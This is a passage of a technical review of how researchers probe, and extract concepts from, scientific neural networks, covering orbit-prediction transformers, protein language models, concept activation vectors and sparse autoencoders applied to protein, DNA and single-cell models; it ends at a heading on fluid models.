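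The network still didn't learn a precise representation of force until the researchers also shortened its attention window, the number of past positions it can use. They probed its layers for the force on the planet and for the geometry of the ellipse, including its long and short axes and its orientation. These are the best R² scores from any layer:

| Past positions available | Force | Geometry of the ellipse |
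|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a long window, the network can fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve, as Kepler would have done. With only two positions, it is natural to take a Newtonian step:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

Here r(t) is the planet's position at time t, Δt is the time between observations, and a is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third bends it towards the sun.

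These results undermine any general claim that a transformer can't learn a Newtonian representation from orbits. They don't show that a transformer will discover the law unaided, because Liu and colleagues chose a window of two knowing that Newton's equation needs only the current and previous positions. A researcher studying an unknown law would have to try different windows without knowing which result to prefer. Choosing the window by accuracy would have given the wrong one here, since the long-window networks made better predictions.

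The "Newtonian" network also learned less than Newton's full law. Its training data contained one planet orbiting a star of fixed mass at a fixed place, so the force per unit of the planet's mass depended only on the planet's position, and the network could not learn how force varies with the masses. The linear probes also do not show whether the network uses force, although the contrast between the two windows is stronger evidence than a single high score.

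The finding that the original transformer has a poor inductive bias towards the Newtonian state still holds. Accurate predictions still don't establish which law a network has learned, and the long-window networks are a particularly clear example. Whether a short-window network would pass the inductive bias probe is a separate question, because the probe tests how a network extrapolates after fine-tuning.

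### Protein contacts and folding physics

The same question applies to protein models, though nobody can write the underlying law in one line. A protein language model learns to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences, without seeing any structures. Researchers can still extract from it which amino acids touch in the folded protein, even when they are far apart in the chain. The model may have learned the physics of folding, or it may have learned which amino acids change together during evolution. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often requires a compensating change in the other, so the two positions vary together across related proteins.

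Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, developed the categorical Jacobian to extract these relationships from ESM-2, the language model behind the structure predictor ESMFold. It works like in-silico mutagenesis, but records the effect of each mutation on the model's scores at every position. If x is the original sequence and x(i→a) is the sequence with amino acid a at position i, then

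J[i, a, j, b] = score of b at position j given x(i→a) − score of b at position j given x

For a protein of 100 amino acids, this table has (100 × 20)² = 4 million entries. To get one number for each pair of positions, the researchers centre the entries, take the square root of the sum of squares over all 20 × 20 amino acid combinations, and subtract the background expected from the averages for each position. The pairs with the highest remaining values are the predicted contacts. The same calculation applied to a standard linear model of coevolution returns that model's own coupling strengths, so the two kinds of model can be compared directly.

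On 1,431 proteins, 80% of ESM-2's top predicted contacts were correct, compared with 67% for a linear model fitted to aligned sequences of related proteins. Larger versions of ESM-2 also had couplings more like the linear model's. This suggests that ESM-2 stores evolutionary statistics in its weights. The team then tested what form these statistics take.

Zhang and colleagues hid a whole protein except for two segments of 11 amino acids that touch each other, then gradually revealed the neighbouring amino acids. For segments more than 100 positions apart, ESM-2 recovered half of the contacts once 30 neighbours were revealed on the outer side of each segment. Revealing amino acids at random was about 2.5 times less effective. The contacts often appeared abruptly. In the protein SusD, ESM-2 predicted no contact between two helices with 13 neighbours revealed on each side, but recovered the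 contact completely with 14. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model recognises pairs of sequence motifs that tend to interact, although they can't rule out that it also stores some complete folds.

Their evidence that ESMFold has not learned folding physics comes from isoforms, versions of a protein that result from splicing the same gene's RNA in different ways. They chose 18 that lack part of a folded region. ESMFold generally predicted that the remaining part would keep its usual shape, as did two other structure predictors, OmegaFold and AlphaFold2. For a version of myoglobin without its first two helices, the predicted structure exposed water-repelling amino acids that the helices would normally cover. Such a structure is physically unlikely, but nobody had measured the real structures of these isoforms.

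Later work supports a large role for evolutionary memory. In *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, Thorstenson (2026) tested contact extraction on 29 proteins that didn't closely resemble known sequences and were deposited after ESM-2's training data was collected. Precision was 30 to 36 percentage points lower than on Zhang and colleagues' proteins. Thorstenson treats this drop as an upper limit on the effect of training-data overlap, because the new proteins may also have been harder.

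In *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, Batra and Keluskar (2026) renamed the amino acids consistently in every sequence, for example by writing every K as W. This leaves the statistical relationships between positions intact, so a classical coevolution model predicts the same contacts. ESM-2 kept only 1.5% of its original top contacts when they shuffled all 20 letters, but about 66% when they swapped letters only within groups of chemically similar amino acids.

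The researchers argue that accurate contacts therefore don't prove that a model computes them from coevolution. The result is weaker evidence against the idea that ESM-2 stores coevolving motifs, since a model that had memorised motifs in the usual alphabet wouldn't recognise them in another. It also doesn't rule out that the model learned physics, because K and W stand for amino acids with different chemistry, and a physical model would change its prediction too. MSA Transformer provides stronger evidence, because it receives the aligned sequences as input and could have computed the statistics from them, yet it kept only 15% of its contacts after a full shuffle.

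Biohub (2026), a biomedical research organisation, argues the opposite about its newer language model, ESMC. In its announcement, it describes the model as having learned the physical rules of proteins well enough to generate working ones. Its researchers used ESMC with a structure predictor to design proteins that would bind to five medical targets. In laboratory tests, 36 to 88% of the small binders worked, depending on the target, as did 15 to 29% of the antibody-based designs. The successful designs had little similarity to sequences in public databases, so the system can't just be retrieving whole proteins. But the success rates don't rule out that it combined familiar motifs in new ways instead of applying physical rules.

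There is also direct evidence that structure predictors use some physical quantities. Lu and colleagues, who steered electric charge in three such models, did the same with hydrophobicity, the tendency to avoid water. Reversing it on the two faces of a helix made the originally water-repelling face 24 to 43 percentage points more exposed, roughly as physics would predict. However, the experiment concerned the part of each network that works out the structure, not the language model. ESMFold, one of the three, also left water-repelling patches exposed in the isoforms, so a network can use a physical quantity sensibly in some proteins without applying the underlying physics consistently.

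### No law or a different one

An inductive bias probe tests a network against a law the researcher has chosen. A network that fails may have learned an equivalent law in another form, a cruder law that suits the training task, or a collection of rules with no simple description.

A network that represented orbits as Kepler's ellipses could do badly on the orbital version of the probe even though its state was complete. If the star's mass is known, the size, shape and orientation of an orbit, together with the planet's place on it, contain the same information as the planet's position and velocity. But a weighted sum of positions and velocities is a complicated function of the ellipse's geometry. The finite version of the probe is less sensitive to this problem because it depends only on whether two states are the same.

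The Othello networks are closer to the second possibility. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) proves that a representation can merge states and still support the best possible next-step predictions, as long as it preserves the distinctions that matter in the training data. The true state of the world may therefore include distinctions that the training task doesn't require, and training a larger network on the same data would not make learning them any more necessary.

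Researchers can distinguish these possibilities only by proposing alternatives and testing them, as Vafa and colleagues did with legal moves and Liu and colleagues did with ellipses. A good match is informative, but repeated failures don't show that the network has learned no law, because researchers may not have tested the right one. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for methods that construct candidates automatically.

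The most useful test cases are ones where two candidate laws make different predictions. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* tested networks that predict how a small molecule fits into a protein. It mutated the protein's pocket so that the molecule should no longer fit, because of shape or electric charge. A physical law would predict that the molecule moves away, while a rule based on familiar complexes would leave it in place. The networks sometimes moved the molecule partly out of the pocket, but they consistently tended to preserve the original arrangement.

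## How concept vectors and sparse autoencoders extract concepts

A probe needs a label for every input it trains on, and an inductive bias probe needs a postulated law. Researchers often have neither. For example, a biologist may have no formula for stress in cells but can recognise stressed cells under a microscope and collect pictures of them. Researchers can learn a concept vector from a collection like this, and they can train a sparse autoencoder without collecting examples of any particular concept.

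### Learning a direction from examples

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Suppose a user wants to know whether stripes matter for the answer "zebra". The user runs pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector v is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped set.

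Up to this point the method is a linear probe. TCAV then measures how the output would respond to a small push along v:

S(x) = ∇f(h) · v

Here h is the activation for picture x, and ∇f(h) is the list of slopes of the "zebra" output with respect to each entry of h. If the slopes are (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so making h slightly more "striped" would raise the output. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive, so 150 pictures out of 200 would give a score of 0.75.

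Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and accept a concept only if its scores consistently differ from 0.5.

The score depends only on the sign of S, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every picture scores 1. S is also a gradient, so a concept scores 0 whenever the output has reached its cap, as it did for the gene with two redundant binding sites.

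The user has to supply the examples, the comparison set, the layer and the output of interest, and the examples may not represent the concept the user intended. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which suggests the vector had partly captured business suits. The comparison set matters as much, because if the positive examples for a DNA model are enhancers with a Sox2 site and the negative ones are random DNA, the vector may represent "enhancer" instead of "Sox2 site".

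### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a whole dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, …, dₙ from unlabelled activations. A common version has three parts:

- Encoder: z = TopK(ReLU(W(h − b)))
- Decoder: ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ
- Loss: ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction

The encoder subtracts an offset b from the activation and computes a weighted sum for each SAE feature, using that feature's row of W. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength zᵢ and adds the results. Training adjusts W, b and the directions to make the loss small over a large collection of activations.

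The limit k makes the directions informative. Without it, a dictionary could rebuild any activation of 1,000 numbers from 1,000 arbitrary independent directions. With only 32 directions available for each activation, the SAE rebuilds activations most accurately when its directions match patterns that recur across many inputs.

The TopK rule goes back to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). Many SAEs instead add a penalty, λ(z₁ + z₂ + …), to the loss, which pushes most strengths to zero but also shrinks the others. If one direction is present at strength 2 and λ is 0.4, the loss (2 − z)² + 0.4z is smallest at z = 1.8. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) lists avoiding this shrinkage among TopK's advantages. A later variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit to a batch of inputs as a whole, so complicated inputs can use more directions than simple ones.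 Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* (2025) describes using BatchTopK on a foundation model for DNA.

Researchers must choose the dictionary size n and the number of active SAE features k. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) expanded activations of 320 numbers from a small version of the protein model ESM-2 into 10,240 SAE features, using a sparsity penalty. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) expanded activations of 1,152 numbers from Geneformer, a foundation model trained on gene activity in single cells, into 4,608 SAE features and kept 32 active. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) kept 16 active for the protein-structure model ESMFold.

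Reconstruction error alone isn't enough to make these choices. Gao and colleagues point out that an unlimited dictionary with k = 1 could give every activation its own direction and reconstruct it perfectly without finding any structure. The size of a dictionary also doesn't show how many concepts a network has. Kendiukhov's 18 SAE dictionaries for Geneformer, one per layer, have 4,608 features each, or 82,944 in total. Of these, 82,525 work, and Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer represents at least that many biological concepts. That count mostly reflects the chosen dictionary size, and the same concept may appear in several layers.

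Some SAE features stop activating during training and never recover. In Gao and colleagues' tests, up to 90% of features became "dead" in this way without countermeasures. The team reduced this to 7% in a 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 by initializing the encoder's weights as a copy of the decoder's directions and training dead features to reconstruct what the others missed. The SAE still lost so much information that when its reconstructions replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with about 10% of the computation.

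The loss also doesn't measure whether the network uses a direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an SAE in which 593 features clustered around one highly variable direction in a language model. Disrupting that direction after the first word fragment barely changed the model's output. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output and later activations had only two features in that cluster.

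### Three concepts in two dimensions

A small example shows what an SAE can recover and where it fails. Take an activation of two numbers and three concepts, with directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Suppose training has found these directions, the rows of W equal them, b is zero and k is 2. The encoder receives the activation (−1, √3). Its weighted sums are −1 for d₁, 1/2 + 3/2 = 2 for d₂ and 1/2 − 3/2 = −1 for d₃. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, and the decoder returns 2d₂ = (−1, √3), the original activation. Two dimensions can therefore represent three concepts without error, provided that only one is present at a time.

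| True strengths | Activation | Weighted sums | Strengths recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 0 | (−1, √3) | −1, 2, −1 | 0, 2, 0 |
| 1, 2, 0 | (0, √3) | 0, 1.5, −1.5 | 0, 1.5, 0 |
| 2, 2, 0 | (1, √3) | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 2, 2, 2 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two concepts are active, each lowers the other's sum by half its own strength. In the second row, the first concept disappears and the second falls from 2 to 1.5. In the last row, the three directions cancel out. Shi and colleagues, who use the same arrangement, note that no decoder could distinguish this case from an input with no concepts.

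The failure in the second row is different because the activation still contains the answer. The only way to build (0, √3) from at most two directions with positive strengths is 1d₁ + 2d₂. No choice of W lets the encoder find the correct strengths for every pair, because the correct strength of d₁ is ReLU(h₁ + |h₂|/√3) and a single weighted sum can't produce the absolute value |h₂|. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves in general that a one-step encoder of this type falls short of the best sparse solution, even when the correct strengths are recoverable.

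How much this matters depends on the data. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) measures the interference between two SAE features as the product of three numbers: the overlap dᵢ·dⱼ, how often both are active, and the average product of their strengths when they are. For the second row, the overlap is −0.5 and the product of the true strengths is 2. The interference is −0.0001 if the two concepts occur together in one input out of 10,000, and −0.2 if they occur together in one out of five. The second case is plausible in regulatory DNA, where binding sites for cooperating proteins cluster.

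### Matrix factorisation and codebooks

Matrix factorisation is an older way to find recurring directions. It stacks many activations into a table H, one row per input, and approximates H as a product ZD, where the rows of D are directions and Z contains their strengths in each input. A common version forbids negative numbers, so the parts can add together but not cancel. The AlphaZero team used this version to find patterns in the network's activations without using labels. There are usually fewer directions than entries in an activation, so if the network stores concepts in superposition, there are too few directions for each concept to have its own.

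Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues (2024), in *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, kept the large dictionary but replaced the encoder with a search. Their codebook method, designed for a foundation model of microscope images, picks the directions that best match the activation, fits their strengths, subtracts the result and repeats on the remainder. On the activation (0, √3), picking one direction at a time, it would first choose d₂ at 1.5, then d₁ at 0.75, then add 0.375 to d₂, approaching the correct strengths of 1 for d₁ and 2 for d₂. Of 8,192 directions, 55 were dead, or unused, compared with 7,640 for a TopK SAE.

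The team also used images of untreated cells to scale down variation that occurs in every experiment, such as differences in cell cycle stage. Otherwise the dictionary would have mainly captured that variation rather than the effects of the genetic changes being studied. This is sensible, but it means the researchers had already decided which differences were worth finding.

### Giving an SAE feature a meaning

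Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces directions without labels, so researchers usually start interpreting a direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. In Kendiukhov's dictionary for Geneformer's first layer, the top genes for SAE feature 3717 include *CDK1* and *CDC20*, which help control cell division, so "cell division" is a reasonable label.

The examples that activate a unit most strongly can be unrepresentative. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found that descriptions based only on these examples were often precise but missed weaker activations, while descriptions based on examples from the whole activation range were sometimes too broad. An overly broad description can still score well. Gao and colleagues mention a high-scoring one that covered every use of "stop", although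 the unit responded only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop".

For proteins and genes, researchers can compare an SAE feature with the labels in annotation databases. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fall inside regions with a given label, and recall is the share of the labelled material on which the feature activates. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

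Simon and Zou adjusted recall because their SAE features were often more specific than the labels. One feature responded to only two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was perfect, but its recall was 0.011, for an F1 of about 0.02. They counted a domain as found if the feature responded anywhere inside it, which raised this feature's recall and F1 to 1. This rule is generous, since a response at a single amino acid is enough.

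Simon and Zou compared 10,240 SAE features in each layer with 433 labels at five activation thresholds, which makes about 22 million combinations per layer. Some would fit well by chance, so they counted a match only if its F1 exceeded 0.5 both in the proteins used to find it and in a separate test set.

Kendiukhov used an enrichment test to check whether an SAE feature's top 20 genes include more members of a known pathway than expected by chance. If 200 of 20,000 genes belong to a pathway, a random list of 20 genes would contain 0.2 of them on average, and the probability of five or more is about one in a million. But testing 4,608 SAE features against 1,000 such pathways takes 4.6 million tests, so several matches this good would occur by chance.

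The Benjamini–Hochberg correction deals with this by ranking all m results from the smallest probability to the largest. It accepts every result up to the last rank i at which the probability is at most 0.05 × i/m. On average, at most about 5% of the accepted matches are then false. But the test still compares each list with genes drawn at random. Genes in the same pathway tend to be active together, so a direction that only tracks which genes rise and fall together can pass easily.

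Language models can write descriptions for SAE features that no database covers. Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet examples of proteins that activated a feature to different degrees and had it describe the feature. They tested each description by having Claude use it to predict the feature's activations on other proteins. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and true activations was 0.72.

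Scores of this kind can be unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), the random choice of example texts accounted for 59% of the variation in one common score for a small language model, while the design of the SAE accounted for less than 7%. The ten best-scoring SAE features from one set of examples overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance, or less.

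A causal intervention tests what an SAE feature does in the network. Simon and Zou found three SAE features that responded to the amino acid glycine where it recurs at every third position, as it does in collagen. They raised these features at a single glycine and left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that the SAE couldn't rebuild. ESM-2 then gave glycine a higher probability at a hidden position three places along. When they raised features that responded to glycine in general, the effect was limited to that position. Paulo and colleagues found that some SAE features are easier to describe by their effects. One feature in a language model had no simple pattern in the inputs that activated it, but activating it made the model produce words about reputation.

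### Known labels and new concepts

Human categories can enter at each of these steps. People notice familiar patterns in the top examples. Claude received database entries along with the proteins, so its descriptions drew on existing vocabulary. Interventions need a predicted effect to look for. Kendiukhov intervened on 50 SAE features that already had rich annotations, and zeroing them changed the predictions for genes matching the annotation more than for other genes, by a median factor of 2.36.

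Familiar concepts can influence which layers and SAEs researchers choose to study, even before they name any features. Goodfire focused on layer 26 of Evo 2 because its SAE features looked the most biologically interesting at first inspection. Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs for each layer and kept the one whose best features matched the database labels most closely. They would therefore have discarded an SAE that found more unfamiliar concepts at the expense of familiar ones.

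Matching SAE features against known labels can't by itself reveal a new concept, because a perfect score means the feature matches a concept already in the database. It can, however, show where a known concept has been missed. One of Simon and Zou's SAE features marks a known motif called the Nudix box, and it responded strongly to a protein that lacked that label in the Swiss-Prot database. Another database did list the motif for that protein, so the apparent false positive was due to a missing annotation in Swiss-Prot.

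A new concept would be among the SAE features that match no database label, along with noise and fragments of familiar concepts. This group is large, since Swiss-Prot labels covered less than 20% of Simon and Zou's SAE features. Many of the rest may still represent known biology. For example, one responded to a type of protein helix that Swiss-Prot doesn't label. Some databases are also small. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, a standard collection of short protein motifs contained only about 350 as of 2025. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams and colleagues (2025) treat SAE features that predict a protein's properties but match no known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms, which is reasonable until someone tests those mechanisms.

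### Transcoders, crosscoders and curved concepts

Three extensions address different limits of the basic SAE. A transcoder predicts a network component's output from its input, so it describes a step of the computation instead of a single activation. However, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many of a transcoder's directions are imperfect copies of neurons the network already had. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several layers, which avoids learning the same concept again in each. Other methods look for concepts that lie along a curve, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs tend to break such a curve into overlapping pieces, so a name for any one SAE feature describes only part of the concept. Grouping SAE features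 that tend to be active together or to exclude each other recovered the whole curve.

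## What sparse autoencoders have found in biology and physics models

Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on models of proteins, genomes, cells, fluids and particle detectors. In most of these models, some SAE features match concepts that specialists already use, though the features in a fluid model correspond only loosely to standard physical quantities. In a protein model and a DNA model, SAE features matched known concepts better than the network's raw activations did. Researchers have much less often tested whether a network uses these concepts to make its predictions. The most careful test, on a neutrino model, found that one output depended on them and another hardly did.

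| Model | Training data | Layers studied | Numbers per activation | SAE features per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 8 million weights | Protein sequences | All 6 | 320 | 10,240 |
| Evo 2, 7 billion weights | DNA from all domains of life | Layer 26 | 4,096 | 32,768 |
| Geneformer | Gene activity in about 30 million cells | All 18 | 1,152 | 4,608 |
| scGPT | Gene activity in about 33 million cells | All 12 | 512 | 2,048 |
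| PolarBERT | Signals from a neutrino detector | Mainly the last of 8 | 256 | 1,024 |

### Proteins

Simon and Zou also compared their SAE features with ESM-2's neurons, using the same Swiss-Prot labels. In the best layer, 2,548 SAE features passed their test for matching a label, compared with at most 46 neurons. The SAE features covered up to 143 different labels and the neurons covered 15.

The first comparison favors the SAE because it has 32 features for every neuron. About 25% of SAE features matched a label, compared with 14% of neurons. The number of different labels matched is more informative, but the SAE's larger number of features also gives it more chances to match each label. The scoring may also have disadvantaged neurons. Simon and Zou scaled each neuron's values from 0 at the lowest to 1 at the highest and counted the neuron as active above a threshold, so a neuron that marks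 a concept with strongly negative values would not have counted as a match.

As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled the numbers within each of ESM-2's weight matrices and trained new SAEs on the scrambled network. None of the new features matched a biological label, although hundreds responded to a single type of amino acid, so dictionary size alone doesn't explain the original SAEs' matches. Each amino acid's identity is in the input and survives random weights, but the network has to infer a binding site from the surrounding sequence.

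An SAE feature can match a label that is too narrow to describe it. Three SAE features with similar directions all matched the label for a barrel-shaped receptor in bacterial membranes. One responded almost exclusively to that receptor, with an F1 of 0.998. The other two, with F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.61, responded to barrel-shaped proteins in general.

Some apparent errors turned out to be gaps in Swiss-Prot. Besides the missing Nudix box, Simon and Zou found a protein that lacked the label for its family of protein-cutting enzymes. An SAE feature for part of that family activated on the protein, and other databases confirmed that it belongs to the family. Another SAE feature activates next to the sites where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar-carrying molecule. Swiss-Prot marks these sites in only a few of the enzymes, so Simon and Zou used one annotated enzyme to propose sites in the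 others, but nobody has confirmed the proposed sites in the laboratory.

*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compared SAE features with laboratory measurements instead of database labels. It counted the positions in a protein where a mutation weakened an SAE feature for a known concept, such as a binding site. The more positions a mutation affected, the more function the protein lost in experiments, although the SAE was not trained on those measurements. ESM-2 is good at predicting the effects of mutations, so the trend may partly reflect how much a mutation disturbs the model's activations overall. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* extended SAEs to ESMFold's language model, the three-billion-weight version of ESM-2.

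### Genomes

Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter in DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained an SAE on a billion of Evo 2's activations, with an average of 64 features active at a time. For each known concept, they looked for SAE features that were more active in DNA with the relevant label than in DNA without it.

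Several SAE features activate on specific parts of genes. One activates on the parts that encode protein, including in bacterial genes. Three more relate to splicing, which removes pieces of RNA called introns and joins together the remaining pieces, called exons. One of these activates on introns, another on the first letters of an exon that follows an intron, and the third on the last letter of an exon before an intron. Other features respond to stretches of DNA that encode helices in a protein, or to motifs resembling known human binding sites.

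A second SAE, trained only on organisms whose cells have a nucleus, has a feature that activates just after certain damaging mutations. Cells read protein-coding DNA three letters at a time, so inserting or deleting a single letter changes how they read everything after it. The feature responds to these mutations, called frameshifts, and to ones that end a protein too early, but much less to milder mutations.

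The SAE features for exons and introns also identified these regions in a gene from the woolly mammoth, whose genome was not in Evo 2's training data. But the African elephant's genome was, and the researchers used the elephant to determine where the mammoth's exons should be. The two animals are close relatives, so the test shows little about how the SAE features would perform on an unfamiliar genome.

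Brixi and colleagues collected prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome, and the surrounding DNA from 100 genomes. They then picked the SAE feature whose average activation differed most between the two, feature 19,746. In *E. coli*, this feature also activated on a CRISPR array, a stretch of DNA in which identical repeats alternate with short segments called spacers. Bacteria copy spacers from viruses and use them to recognise the same virus later.

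SAE feature 19,746 may activate on CRISPR spacers because Evo 2 recognises the viral DNA in them, or because it has learned that DNA following a CRISPR repeat usually comes from a virus. To test this, Brixi and colleagues scrambled the letters of every spacer and left the repeats alone. The activation pattern didn't change, and the feature also activated after the last repeat in the array. In this array, then, the feature responds to the DNA's position and not to its viral origin. The researchers also tested arrays with scrambled repeats, and they concluded that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses rather than having memorised viral sequences. Someone using the feature as a virus detector would therefore get false positives from meaningless DNA between repeats.

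Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, tested the same SAE feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it was active almost only in prophages, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. After they smoothed the signal and grouped nearby activations, the feature scored 0.636, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained with labels on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the specialised program geNomad scored about 0.79. The single feature came close to the trained classifier, but Brixi and colleagues had chosen it using geNomad's annotations, so both relied on labels.

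"Prophage" may also be too narrow a name for SAE feature 19,746. Some of the regions it activates on outside annotated prophages contain genes for cutting and rearranging DNA, which other kinds of mobile DNA also carry. Lindsey and colleagues saw the same difficulty with genomic models in general. They reviewed 305 regions that the models had flagged outside known prophages and judged only 22 to be likely viruses. Many of the others showed weak viral signals or looked like other mobile DNA.

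*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAE features with Evo 2's raw activations on 55 concepts from human genome annotations. SAE features were more interpretable for 42 of them, and 26 of those had an F1 above 0.7. SAEs trained on the middle layers did best. Training the SAE on several species and on longer stretches of DNA improved its recovery of these concepts, so a concept missing from one SAE may still be present in Evo 2.

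These results are evidence that information about genes and viruses can be read from Evo 2's activations, but they don't show that Evo 2 uses the SAE features to predict the next letter. The journal version of the Evo 2 paper, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), fairly describes the features as "representations associated with biological features".

### Cells

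Geneformer receives a cell as a list of genes ranked by activity, while scGPT receives the activity values themselves. Kendiukhov trained SAEs on every layer of both, using 2,000 cells from the K562 leukaemia cell line for Geneformer and 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells for scGPT. In Geneformer, 43,241 of the 82,525 working features (52%) matched at least one entry in five databases of gene functions and interactions. In scGPT, 7,595 of 24,527 (31%) did.

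Geneformer's early layers had many SAE features for basic processes such as DNA repair, while a later layer had more for activities of the whole cell, such as developing into a specialised type. But the matches between features and biological labels are loose, with 336,067 in total, or an average of nearly eight per matched feature. Some of these labels are overlapping entries for the same process, but a feature with eight labels doesn't necessarily represent one concept.

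Kendiukhov also argues that Geneformer stores its concepts in superposition, because 99.8% of SAE features lie more than about 46 degrees from every one of the 50 directions along which the activations vary most. This test can't distinguish superposition from its absence. If Geneformer stored exactly 1,152 concepts in 1,152 perpendicular directions, with no superposition, each of the 50 directions could lie within 46 degrees of at most two concepts. At least 1,052 concepts, or 91%, would then still be more than 46 degrees from all 50 directions.

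There is better evidence that Geneformer uses some of the SAE features. Kendiukhov tested 50 of them by switching each one off. For 30, this changed the predictions for genes that matched the feature's label more than twice as much as the predictions for other genes. The most selective feature, labelled as restraining cell specialisation, affected predictions for matching genes 114 times as much. None of the 50 features tested in scGPT reached a twofold difference. Kendiukhov had not kept the original gene activity values for scGPT and set them all to 1, so the unnatural input may explain the negative result.

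*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports more success with interventions. It studied scGPT, Geneformer and scFoundation, and found SAE features for both biological and technical signals. A typical technical signal is a difference between two batches of cells caused by how a laboratory handled them. Changing SAE features reduced unwanted technical effects and preserved the main biological signal, so an SAE can help correct for a confounder as well as detect it. The three models encoded the information differently, so a catalogue of one model's SAE features may not apply to another.

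Related methods also work on images of cells. Donhauser and colleagues used a codebook method to extract directions from a microscopy model. These directions correlated with cell type and with which gene researchers had altered.

### Co-expression and regulation

A model of gene activity could learn which genes are active together, or which genes control which. Suppose a protein A switches on genes B and C. The activity of B and C will rise and fall together, a pattern called co-expression, and a network can predict one from the other without representing A's role. If an experimenter then turns down B, and B doesn't affect C, C should stay the same. But a network that has learned only co-expression would predict that C falls too.

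Kendiukhov tested whether Geneformer's SAE features reflect how genes control one another, using data from experiments that had turned down one gene at a time in K562 cells. The experiments used CRISPR interference, which blocks a cell from copying the chosen gene into RNA. The test covered 100 genes, with 20 cells for each. Of these genes, 48 encode transcription factors, which are proteins that turn other genes up or down. The TRRUST database lists some of the genes that each one controls.

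The test had three steps:

1. Run the altered cells through Geneformer and encode the activations from layer 11 with the SAE.
2. Find the SAE features whose activation differs clearly from that in unaltered cells.
3. For each transcription factor, check whether the top genes of those SAE features include more of its known targets than expected by chance.

Turning down a gene changed at least one SAE feature in 92 of the 100 cases. But the changed features corresponded to the transcription factor's known targets in only 3 of 48 cases, or 6.2%. This might have been because the SAE was trained on a single type of cell, so Kendiukhov trained new SAEs on a mixture of K562 and healthy cells. The success rate at layer 11 rose to 5 of 48, or 10.4%. It was lower at the other three layers tested, with no successes at the first layer and one at the last.

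Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes are expressed together and which belong to the same pathways, but very little about which genes control which, and that this limitation is in the model, not the SAE. The first conclusion is plausible because Geneformer learned from snapshots of cells, which contain much less information about cause and effect than experiments that change one gene. Kendiukhov suggests adding data from such experiments to the training set.

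However, the test might have missed regulatory knowledge even if Geneformer had it. On average, only 2.5 SAE features responded to each altered gene, so with 20 top genes per feature, the third step searched only about 50 genes for targets. TRRUST also lists only a fraction of the true targets, as Kendiukhov acknowledges. The successes look unstable too, because none of the three transcription factors that passed with the first SAE passed with the second. If each check used the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce two or three successes in 48. Retraining the SAE rules out one explanation for the low rate but doesn't address these problems. It would be useful to run the third step directly on the genes whose measured activity changed most. If few transcription factors passed that test either, the low rate would be weak evidence about what Geneformer has learned.

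### Fluids
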